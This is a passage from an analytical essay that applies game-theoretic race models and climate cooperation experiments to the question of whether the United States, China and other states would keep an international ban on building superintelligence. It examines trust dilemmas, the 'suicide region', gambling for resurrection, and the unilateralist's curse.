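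Under the same condition, a state could decide that AGI is too dangerous to race for and still break a ban for the sake of the systems that come before it. A country that accelerates alone would probably gain more from its better products and weapons, which makes T larger than R. If c is raised to 4, so that joint caution would be stable in a single round, and the chance of arrival stays at 10 percent, an extra return of just over 0.11 per round is enough to make a country accelerate.

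Countries do better if they can respond to each other. Abraham and colleagues examine a "grim trigger" strategy, under which both countries stay cautious until one of them accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If the interim returns are the same on every path, caution is stable when c is greater than a(0.5 − x)G, which is 0.3 in the example instead of 3. The threshold is lower because the defector gets a head start for only one round, and there is a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives in that round. This result depends on the rival noticing at once. If a country could accelerate in secret for years, its head start would be worth far more.

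In the model, both countries have the same view of the risks and benefits, but Abraham and colleagues stress that cooperation needs more than that. They expect incentives to keep favoring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on common knowledge of the danger. Even if two leaders are both privately frightened, the danger is not common knowledge unless each knows that the other believes in it, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

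Suppose that A and B both put the risk at 20 percent, so each must be at least 44 percent sure that the other will comply for restraint to make sense. If A thinks there is an even chance that B's leader is a skeptic who will build regardless, A must be 89 percent sure that B would comply under a leader who isn't a skeptic. B may have the same doubt about A, and A knows this. Each could end up building because it cannot tell that the other is frightened too. A state that publicly acknowledged the danger, at some sacrifice to itself, could reassure its rival in a way that a secret intelligence assessment with the same conclusion could not.

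In a later RAND model, repetition makes competition worse. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as choosing whether to cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time, such as misalignment or the spread of dangerous systems. Repetition alone is therefore not enough to secure cooperation. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, it helps when caution brings benefits along the way or when a rival can punish defection quickly, but neither condition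 is guaranteed.

### When one state is ahead

The United States and China may not be equally capable, and a gap between them affects which one is tempted to race. Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium in which a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. If no catastrophe occurs, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − V, where V is the winner's advantage. When V is 1, the winner takes everything. If a catastrophe occurs, each state loses C.

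The chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on a measure of uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−gap/σ)). When σ is small, even a slight lead decides the outcome. Racing while the rival pauses works like an increase in capability, and this advantage is larger when σ is small. With σ at 0.1, racing against an equally capable but paused rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 percent.

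Each state has two thresholds for C. Let r be the risk from racing, let g be r/σ, and let k be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state will honor a pause that its rival also honors if

C > (V/r)(1 − e^(−g))k − 1.

It will pause even while its rival races if

C > [(1 − r)V/r](e^g − 1)k − 1.

The two states have different values of k, so there are four thresholds in all. Roussel and colleagues use them to define four strategic "worlds":

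- **Preemption**: racing by both states is the only stable outcome.
- **Trust**: joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony**: both states find it rational to pause.
- **Subversion**: the frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.

For equal rivals with V at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas imply that both states race if C is below about 1.6, face a problem of trust if it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and pause whatever the other does if it is higher. Victory is worth 1 here and a safe defeat is worth zero, so a C of 1.6 means that catastrophe is 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. A leader who saw no difference between defeat and catastrophe would have a C of zero and would race.

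A frontrunner with a lead of 0.2 has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states pause. It would honor a joint pause at any value of C, even zero, because it expects to win anyway and racing would only add danger. The laggard is unlikely to win under a joint pause, so it honors one only if C is above about 3.6. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses even though it knows the laggard will race. Above 3.6, joint pausing is the only stable outcome, and the trust problem disappears because the laggard can count on the frontrunner to pause out of self-interest.

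Making victory less valuable or less predictable lowers the thresholds. If V falls from 1 to 0.7, so that the loser keeps some of the benefits, the thresholds for equal rivals fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In effect, a higher σ means that a lead or a burst of speed does less to decide the race. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins. Governments could reduce V by agreeing to share benefits, but σ may be hard to influence by policy.

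A "pause" in this model is not an indefinite ban, because somebody always wins. A frontrunner is willing to pause because it keeps its 88 percent chance of a safe victory, which it would have to give up under a ban. If a world without superintelligence is worth 0.5 to each state, halfway between victory and defeat, either state might gain by breaking a ban. With its rival not building at all, it would face no competition, and building would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is better than 0.5 until C reaches about 2.3. The frontrunner would therefore break a ban if C were below 2.3, though it would keep a pause whatever the value of C, while the laggard would find the ban easier to keep than the pause. American willingness to accept either a ban or a pause is thus weak evidence about its willingness to accept the other.

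The model also assumes that both states share one estimate of C, so it cannot represent a leader who discounts the danger while the rival fears it. It can show only that a moratorium could be in a state's interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the model from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says the prisoner's dilemma argument tacitly assumes that the harm from losing control would be smaller than the benefit of supremacy. The essay concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still make that assumption.

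### The "suicide region"

David Tan, a finance professor who studies strategic risk, thinks that even a correct view of the danger would not stop a race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy AGI at any moment. Time spent on safety research makes the system safer, but a state that waits may find that its rival has deployed first. If the winner takes everything and I is the cost of building, the first state to deploy gets

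(1 − q)W − qD − I.

The other state wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe if things go wrong, so it gets −qD. Because −qD appears in both payoffs, it cancels when a state compares them. Leading is better than following whenever (1 − q)W is greater than I, no matter how large D is. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect."

Let W be 10, D be 90, I be 1 and q be 20 percent. A state that deploys first can expect 8 − 18 − 1, or −11. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −18. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to lose by doing so and both states would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region." In this example, it covers every prize between 1.25, above which leading is better than following, and 23.75, above which deploying first has a positive expected payoff. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If D doubled, the lower boundary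 would stay the same and the upper one would rise to 46.25.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) gives a condition for the region to exist. The expected damage qD must exceed IS/(1 − 2S), where S is the loser's share of the prize. If the winner takes everything, S is zero and any expected damage is enough.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes it more reluctant to attack. In Tan's race, a state that refrains from deploying is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Tan concludes that "warning shots," meaning AI disasters short of extinction, would not slow the race. In a stag hunt they might slow it a great deal, because they could raise both states' estimates of q and let each see that the other was alarmed. A serious accident would therefore test which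 game the two states are playing.

Tan's *The nuclear fallacy* makes a stronger claim, that Washington and Beijing would race even if the chance of catastrophe were high, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published the article in January 2026. Its claim goes beyond the formal model, in which the loser of a safe race gets nothing, and implies that L is greater than D. Some leaders may well have that preference, and it can't be refuted. But under the required-confidence formula, joint restraint is stable even when L is enormous, if each state is sure enough that the other will hold back.

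Restraint is less stable when a state distrusts its rival's competence. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own safety work is better has an extra reason to build superintelligence first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium," and it equals the loss from a catastrophe (D) multiplied by the difference between the two projects' risks. If a leader expects a 20 percent risk from the home project and 40 percent from the rival's, and D is nine times the prize for winning (W), the premium is 1.8W, more than twice the expected prize of 0.8W. To comply with a ban, that leader would need to be about 62 percent confident that the rival was complying too, up from 44 percent. In this case, the leader who is most afraid of a catastrophe has the strongest reason to race, unless someone can show that the rival has stopped.

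### Why two models of the same race disagree

*The Manhattan Trap* starts from assumptions much like Tan's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They conclude that the United States and China are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. So they don't disagree with Tan about how powerful the technology would be or whether leaders understand it.

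The most important difference is whether the rival has a choice. Tan draws this contrast with Abraham and colleagues, who study countries that have yet to decide whether to race. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. This amounts to setting p to zero in the required-confidence formula. If B is certain to build, A builds too, however large D is. Katzke and Futerman would agree, because joint racing is also stable in a trust dilemma, and would dispute only that B is certain to build.

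Even a state that cares only about survival may decide to race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction. Building carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20 percent, so it builds. But the 20 percent is an estimate of what China will do, and if inspections reduced it to 5 percent, the United States would hold back even if it feared Chinese domination just as much.

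How much inspections must reduce suspicion depends on how much better joint restraint is than a race. *The Manhattan Trap* illustrates the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each for joint cooperation and 1 each for joint defection. If a lone defector gets 2 and the state it betrays gets 0, a state should cooperate as long as it is more than 11 percent sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But their figures are illustrative, and the result depends on a lone defector getting very little. A leader who expects to keep control of superintelligence would put that payoff much higher.

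In Tan's basic model, the catastrophe falls equally on both states, which is why it cancels out. *The Manhattan Trap* adds dangers that fall mainly on the builder. A nuclear power that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the builder's data centers and chip factories, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, before the project was finished. It would have no such reason to attack a state that wasn't building. Success would also concentrate power at home, since whoever controlled the system could overwhelm every other institution in the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably end liberal democracy in the United States. That prospect would be less of a deterrent to a ruler who expected to be in control.

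These losses also matter in Tan's model. Tan shows that a penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system does not cancel out, so the state needs a larger prize before it will deploy. In the numerical example, deploying first was worth −11 and following was worth −18. If the builder also expected to lose more than 7 to an attack, it would do better by waiting, even with its rival about to deploy. A coalition could therefore deter deployment by threatening an attack, provided the threat is believable and does not itself start a war.

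The two models may describe different moments. Tan's fits two governments that are already close to superintelligence and have no agreement, and shows how hard it would be for either to stop first. *The Manhattan Trap* fits a ban that both have begun to observe. A ban negotiated in the middle of a race would have to move the two states from the first situation to the second, raising p from near zero to the level that D, W and L require. Tan doubts that a voluntary pause could do this, because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. In a stag hunt the payoffs don't have to change, but each state needs a reason to believe that the other has stopped.

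Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could make restraint stable. A state that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time would not have to fear coming second, and could consider only whether deployment was worth the risk. But if monitoring showed that the rival was about to succeed, the state that was behind might rush out an unsafe system of its own. This is an argument for stopping both states early, as the MIRI draft tries to do, so that neither gets close to succeeding.

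Tan's remedy for the final sprint is to share the prize. With the numbers used above, the loser would have to receive about 49 percent of it for the states to wait as long as their joint interest required. A ban could include a similar promise about any superintelligence its members later agreed to build. Kapelko objects that such remedies need an authority that can coerce the players, and none exists above states. The promise would be hardest to enforce against a state that had just won a decisive military advantage.

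## What experiments show about groups facing a shared catastrophe

The models of a race assume that leaders work out their best move and then make it. Researchers studying climate negotiations have tested how real people behave in a similar position, using games in which everyone in a group loses money unless enough of them make a sacrifice. None involved AI, so any lesson for a ban on superintelligence is an inference.

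### Fear of a shared loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, players put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and they could not talk to each other. If the fund reached €120 by the end, they kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they risked losing everything they had left. The researchers set this risk at 90, 50 or 10 percent, and ten groups played at each level.

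| Risk of losing everything | Each player keeps, if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average, if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of disaster was 10 percent, players did better on average by keeping their money, and at 50 percent it made no difference. The disaster was clearly worth preventing only at 90 percent, and even then half the groups narrowly failed. At that risk, the game is a six-player stag hunt, in which paying makes sense only if the others pay too.

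Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, blames the failures on the rule against talking, and shows how a treaty could have prevented them by ensuring that no player gains by leaving. Suppose that under the treaty each of the six players pays €20, but if one leaves, the other five pay only €84 between them. The leaver then has to pay €36 to save the group and ends up with €4, instead of the €20 it would have kept by staying in.

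A later experiment supports Barrett's explanation. Hurlstone, White and Newell used almost the same game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with dollars instead of euros, but let players make nonbinding proposals and pledges. Nine of ten groups reached a known target of $120. Governments can negotiate too, so it seems that they could act on a shared fear of superintelligence more easily than players who had to guess what the others would do.

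### Two kinds of uncertainty

People may not know how much they would lose in a catastrophe, or how far they can go before they cause one. In 2012, Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment that varied these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each player in a group of ten could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15.

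When players knew exactly how many chips they needed to prevent the loss, they were almost certain to cooperate, and uncertainty about the size of the loss barely changed that. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know the number of chips.

*Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) reports results for ten groups that knew how many chips they had to buy to avoid a catastrophe and ten that didn't. Groups that knew they needed 150 chips bought 151 on average, and eight of the ten avoided the catastrophe. Groups that knew only that the number was between 100 and 200 bought 77 on average. For nine of them the catastrophe was certain, and the tenth reduced its probability by only 7 percent. Fear still had some effect, because groups that faced no catastrophe bought only 49 chips.

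The players with an unknown line proposed high targets for their group, averaging 166 chips, but then bought fewer than half that number. If governments behave similarly, a government could sincerely endorse a ban on superintelligence and still be unwilling to bear its share of the burden.

### Why an uncertain line does not deter

When a group has bought just enough chips to be safe, a player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 but gives up the 5 cents it would have paid back, for a net gain of €0.95. If the players know the threshold for catastrophe, withholding that chip costs the player €15 for certain, so nobody is tempted to do it.

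Now suppose the line is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of R chips. Withholding one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1/R, which costs the player 15/R on average. The player contributes if 15/R is greater than 0.95, and so only if R is below about 15.8. In general, cooperation is stable if

R ≤ X / (c − b),

where X is each player's loss in a catastrophe, c is the cost of an expensive chip, and b is the benefit that its buyer gets back.

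If the range is 20 chips wide, a player who withholds one chip gains €0.95 but loses only €0.75 on average. The group of ten loses €7.50 in total on average, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect. If the loss might be €5 or €25 with equal probability, a player who crosses a known line still loses €15 on average. Barrett assumes players are neutral about risk, so only the average matters to them. But that average has to be large. In the game with the €120 target, reducing the risk from 90 to 10 percent removed the reason to cooperate.

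### How much uncertainty a group can tolerate

The formula predicts that behavior will change sharply when the range around the threshold is about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with 500 students in fifty groups in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. The threshold averaged 150 chips in every version of the experiment, and only the range around it varied.

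| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

With a range of 145 to 155, the six groups that did not eliminate the risk still had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping the catastrophe. With a range of 140 to 160, every group suffered it. Promises also became less reliable as the range widened, so players had less reason to trust each other when they most needed to.

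These players had only one chance to contribute, whereas countries can watch each other and adjust. In the ten-round game that Hurlstone and colleagues ran, uncertainty did less damage. Groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the target was $120, and a 42 percent chance when it could be anything from $0 to $240. Some groups received a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A range of $84 to $156 did not help (38 percent). A range of $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but with only ten groups of each kind, the increase was not statistically significant. Even then, most groups aimed for the middle of the range, although about $2 more from each player would have made them completely safe.

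Knowing where a threshold lies may not be enough if avoiding it is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 people in groups of five. The experiment compared a target that required half of the players' money with one that required three-quarters. When players knew the target, every group reached the cheaper one, but only 64 percent reached the more expensive one. When the expensive target was uncertain, 28 percent of groups contributed enough to reach its average value. Groups that learned midway that the target was higher than they had thought did little better, even when the warning was precise.

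### One more step toward superintelligence

Nobody knows what scale of training would produce a system that escapes human control, so a ban would have to set limits without knowing exactly where the danger begins. A leader might be sure that one of the next 100 steps of AI development will cause a catastrophe, but think each step equally likely to be the fatal one. This leader's q is 100 percent, since building superintelligence would certainly end in disaster, but the next step carries a risk of only 1 percent. By the break-even formula, the leader takes that step if a catastrophe would be less than 99 times as bad as the step is good. A state could therefore agree completely with Yudkowsky and Soares about superintelligence and still break the much lower training limits in the MIRI draft.

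The danger grows with each step the world survives. After 90 safe steps, the next one carries a 10 percent risk, and a consistent leader would by then be far more cautious. But a leader might instead take those 90 safe steps as evidence that the warnings were wrong.

The formula also gives some reason to think restraint could survive more uncertainty in AI than in the laboratory. The range that players can tolerate grows in proportion to the loss. If the €15 loss had been €150, cooperation would have been stable with a range of up to about 158 chips, wider than any range in the experiment. If a leader thought a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as one more step would be good, they would refuse a step that carried a 1 percent risk of it. Many people would say extinction is at least that much worse than a slightly better AI model is good. Barrett notes that if countries put no upper limit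 on how bad a loss could be, each would want to act to prevent it whatever the others did.

Barrett finds that fear can sometimes sustain cooperation even when the location of the line is uncertain. This requires a very large loss, little uncertainty and a small number of countries, and he thinks climate change does not fit these conditions. Superintelligence may fit them better, because the loss could be total and few states are likely to be capable of building it, but uncertainty about the line remains a problem. Leaders are also unlikely to spread the risk evenly over 100 steps. If the last model did no great harm, they may put the risk of the next one close to zero, and then even an enormous loss would hardly deter them.

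A ban could therefore benefit more from better knowledge of where the danger begins than of how bad the catastrophe would be. But if the experiments with warnings are a guide, a vague finding that danger is getting closer might change very little.

### Can an agreed limit replace the unknown line?

States could agree to treat a specific amount of compute as the danger line, as the MIRI draft does with its limit of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could then check compliance against that limit, and each state would know exactly what the others had promised.

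The known threshold in the experiments worked because crossing it brought disaster. Crossing a negotiated limit usually would not, and everybody would know this because DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded the limit in the MIRI draft without causing a disaster. A leader tempted to exceed the limit slightly would be in the same position as a player who didn't know where the threshold was.

Climate diplomacy has had this difficulty with its temperature target. In 2009, governments agreed in Copenhagen to keep warming below 2°C, and within a year they were discussing 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement includes both figures. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that there is no scientific consensus that danger begins at 2°C, which makes that threshold less credible as a deterrent.

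If a violation has no natural penalty, the members of a treaty have to impose one. Barrett jokingly suggests building a doomsday machine that would set off a catastrophe once greenhouse gases reached a fixed level. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used trade restrictions instead. These made each country want to take part as long as the others did, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The MIRI draft's restrictions on selling AI chips to outsiders might do something similar, if losing access to the chips hurt a state more than exceeding the limit helped it.

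In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading those who mitigate*, Milinski and Innocenti added interim targets to the six-player game, and everyone in a group lost money whenever it missed one. Contributions rose before each deadline and then fell, and about as many groups reached the final target as in a version without interim losses. These penalties applied equally to players who had paid their share and players who hadn't. Sanctions under a superintelligence ban would fall on the violator, so they might work better.

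In the same experiment, repeated losses did not make the groups more successful, which is relevant to the hope that minor AI disasters would frighten governments into restraint. However, the players knew the rules and the risk from the start, so they learned nothing new about the final catastrophe from a loss, whereas governments might learn something new from a serious AI accident.

A very low limit would leave a wide margin of safety but require states to give up more. The drop from 100 to 64 percent in the larger experiment suggests that the larger sacrifice could reduce compliance even if every state knew exactly where the limit was.

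### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In all these games contributions add up, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. Milinski and Innocenti found that 190 of their 540 players, about 35 percent, paid less than their fair share, but the others often covered the shortfall. In one group with four such players, the remaining two paid £40 and £28 to reach the target of £120. Groups usually failed only when they had too many selfish players for the others to make up the difference.

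No state could make up for another's defection from a ban in this way, because a single escaped superintelligence would endanger everyone. Barrett's treaty deters a player from leaving by shifting more of the burden onto it. That would not work either, because the remaining members could reduce their own sacrifice only by building more advanced AI themselves.

A ban might therefore be much more fragile than cooperation in the laboratory. However, the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes the selfish players as gambling that the rest of the group would pay more out of fear of the shared loss, which is different from simply being indifferent to disaster. A leader who knew that nobody could make up for a defection could not make that gamble. The results don't show that 35 percent of states would break a ban.

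The temptation to defect also differs, because a player who held back in these games saved a few euros, whereas a state that builds superintelligence may hope to dominate its rivals. The games had no such prize, and no fear that a rival would win it. In the ten-round games, players also saw everyone's contributions after each round. This is equivalent to perfect inspections, so we can learn little from these results about a state that might build in secret.

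Most of the players were students, and the sums were small. Barrett and Dannenberg gave each player an extra €20 so that nobody would lose money overall. Governments have advisers, intelligence services and years to negotiate, which could make them better at cooperating. But they also have to answer to generals, companies and voters who may want different things.

The experimenters told every player what would cause the catastrophe and how likely it was, and the players had no reason to doubt them. Even when the threshold for catastrophe was uncertain, everyone in a group was given the same range. No one can give governments such figures for superintelligence, and a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would not behave like any of these players.

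## The leader who discounts the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a defector to be a leader who doesn't understand the threat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they write that the argument is not hard to follow once someone considers it, so they see the main task as getting leaders to listen. But a leader might understand the argument and still build superintelligence.

### Five reasons to build

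A leader builds when q, their estimate of the risk, is below the break-even risk,

q* = (W − b) / (W + D).

A leader may therefore build because their q is low or because their q* is high. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind the leader whose q is low, whose mind better evidence about AI could change.

Other leaders have a high q*. Some value victory more than most people would, perhaps because they hope to settle an old national grievance, which makes W larger. Some mind a catastrophe less, which makes D smaller. Others expect to lose power or suffer some other grave setback if they comply, which makes b negative. The table starts from a secure leader with W = 1 and D = 9.

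| Leader | W | D | b | Break-even risk (q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure in office | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| Prizes victory three times as much | 3 | 9 | 0 | 25% |
| Minds a catastrophe a third as much | 1 | 3 | 0 | 25% |
| Faces a grave setback by complying | 1 | 9 | −5 | 60% |
| Sure to lose power by complying, and thinks that as bad as a catastrophe | 1 | 9 | −9 | 100% |

The last leader never stops, because building always offers some chance of an outcome better than the one that complying would bring.

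If all five leaders put the risk at 95 percent, only the last would build, but at 20 percent all except the secure leader would. If the best evidence supported the lower figure, many leaders could fully understand the danger and still have a reason to build.

A leader may also think that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, as Tan assumes the rival will. In the two-state race with D = 9W and L = W, a leader who is 90 percent sure that the rival is building will build too unless the risk exceeds 53 percent.

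The physicist Joseph Rotblat reasoned in this way about the atomic bomb. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, recount that in 1939 he realized that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. He considered the discovery a threat to mankind and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in his colleagues, which by this account set off the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Because he had understood the weapon from the start, only better information about Germany could have corrected his mistake.

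### A leader who expects to fall

Political scientists say that leaders who take great risks because they are about to lose office anyway are "gambling for resurrection." Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, model a public deciding whether to keep a leader who has taken the country into a war. The public knows much less than the leader, so it can't tell whether the decision was wise and has to judge by the result. Removing leaders who lose wars discourages reckless ones from starting them. But it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to fight on when a well-informed public would end the war, because peace would mean removal and a lucky turn might still keep them in office.

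Superintelligence could be such a gamble for a government that was losing a war or falling steadily behind a rival. Let f be the chance that a leader falls from power if the country complies with a ban, and assume that success in building would remove this danger. If the leader thinks falling is as bad as a catastrophe, then b is −9f, and with W = 1 and D = 9 the break-even risk is

q* = (1 + 9f) / 10.

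A 10 percent chance of falling raises q* from 10 to 19 percent, and an even chance raises it to 55 percent.

These figures probably overstate the danger from most failing leaders. A prime minister who expects to lose an election faces a disappointment, so b might be −0.5, which gives a q* of 15 percent. Even a dictator who expects execution may care about people who would outlive him. If his own death accounts for a third of D, and the deaths of his children and everyone else for the rest, b is −3 and q* is 40 percent. His q* reaches 100 percent only if he considers his own fall as bad as the end of the world.

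The gamble also helps only if it succeeds before the leader loses power. A general can order another offensive within weeks, but a leader who will be gone in six months gains nothing from a project that takes five years. The leader would also need engineers, officers and officials, who might expect to survive a change of government. Their b is close to zero, so they have good reason to stall the project or report it to foreign inspectors.

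Complying may itself look dangerous to an autocrat. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi both ended their nuclear programs and later lost their regimes and their lives. A paper from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, warns that authoritarian leaders may now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions. A ruler who suspects that disarming caused either man's downfall, even wrongly, will see danger in giving up a powerful technology. The ban's supporters would have to persuade that ruler that they did not also want a new government.

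### What Mao and Castro said about nuclear war

People who doubt that fear of death will restrain every leader often cite Mao Zedong. In November 1957 he told a conference of communist parties in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and perhaps half. He said this "would not be that bad" (Mao, 1957, *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech*). He predicted that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would more than recover within a century.

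In the formula, this is a leader with a small D and a large W. However, Mao's reasoning depends on there being survivors. He was describing a terrible war that his side would eventually win, so his argument does not extend to human extinction. A leader who shared his outlook might refuse to build a superintelligence that would kill everyone, yet accept the risk of one that would kill half of humanity. To persuade such a leader, advocates of a ban have to show that the catastrophe would kill everyone, which is harder than showing that it would be very bad.

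Mao was also probably less indifferent than he sounded. In the same speech he called the prospect of war very scary, said that the enemy would be imposing it on China, and urged his allies to use all means to secure fifteen years of peace. He wanted to convince his audience that the West was weak. Seeming unafraid of war may also frighten opponents into concessions, so even a terrified leader would have had a reason to talk like this.

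The wording is uncertain too. The passage about half of humanity comes from a Russian archive and is a translation of a translation. Mao also edited the speech, and the edited Chinese text, *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957), differs from the unedited Russian version even in its opening remarks. In the Chinese text he says that the East Wind now prevails over the West Wind, while in the Russian version he first asks which will defeat the other.

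In January 1965, the American journalist Edgar Snow asked Mao about similar remarks attributed to him. According to Snow's *Interview with Mao*, Mao did not recall saying that China could survive a nuclear war because of its huge population, but said he might have. He said that calling the bomb a "paper tiger" was a figure of speech, and that nuclear war was certainly not a good thing. China had tested its first bomb three months earlier. Mao told Snow that China did not want many bombs, since probably no nation would dare to use them.

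Fidel Castro was closer to a leader who expects to fall. On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that if the United States invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union must never let the Americans strike first with nuclear weapons and should eliminate that danger for good in an act of legitimate defense. Khrushchev took this as a proposal for a nuclear first strike. Castro answered that he had meant only a response to an invasion, and that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them.

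On either reading, Castro was prepared to see his country destroyed, but only once an invasion had begun. His b was then enormously negative, and it would have returned to near zero if the invasion had not come. Neither man controlled the weapons he was talking about. Mao acknowledged in 1957 that the bomb belonged to the Soviet Union, and Castro was writing to the person who would have to give the order. Their words are therefore weak evidence of what either would have done if the decision had been his.

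### The most optimistic estimate decides

Even if only a few leaders in a hundred would build, the unilateralist's curse could still defeat a ban. Bostrom and colleagues model the curse with N people who each estimate the value of a step that affects everyone, and take it if their estimate is positive. The step is actually harmful, but each estimate includes a random error. If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks the step worthwhile, the chance that at least one does is

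P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the step's true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging the step beneficial, and with four people the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 percent, even though everyone in the model is unbiased and wants what is best for all. The average estimate tends to get more accurate as a group grows, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate, which tends to move further above the true value.

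Leaders who want to win a race are less public-spirited than the people in the model. Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it, but a leader gains W only by building first. Leaders may therefore build more readily than the model suggests, but the chance that at least one builds still rises with the number of capable states. If each capable state's leader has an independent 5 percent chance of building, reducing the number of these states from ten to two lowers the chance that at least one builds from about 40 percent to about 10 percent. A ban is therefore much safer while few states have the means to build.

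Those figures fall if leaders tend to make the same errors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a reassuring discovery misleads the whole world. If that happens, each leader has a 50 percent chance of deciding to build; otherwise nobody does. Each leader's overall chance of building is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of ten states builds falls from 40 percent to 10 percent.

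Correlation makes failure rarer but worse. In this example, when the ban fails, an average of five of the ten states want to build at the same time. Supporters of a ban rely on worried powers to deter one that doubts the danger, but half of those powers would no longer be worried.

Changes of leader make it more likely that some state will eventually want to build superintelligence. If a ban lasts thirty years and each state gets a new leader every five, two states have twelve leaders between them. If each leader independently has a 5 percent chance of wanting to build it, the chance that at least one of the twelve does is 46 percent. For ten states, with sixty leaders, it is 95 percent. The MIRI draft treaty might have to last for decades, so turnover in Washington and Beijing could matter more than the number of smaller states that join the race.

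New leaders usually come from the same parties and rely on the same advisers as the old ones, so these figures are too high. A long breakout time can reduce the danger much further. If building superintelligence takes longer than one leader's term, a successor can cancel the project, and the ban fails only if two such leaders hold office in a row. For two states over thirty years, the chance of that is about 2 percent. A long breakout time gives less protection against a ruler who stays in power for decades or chooses a successor.

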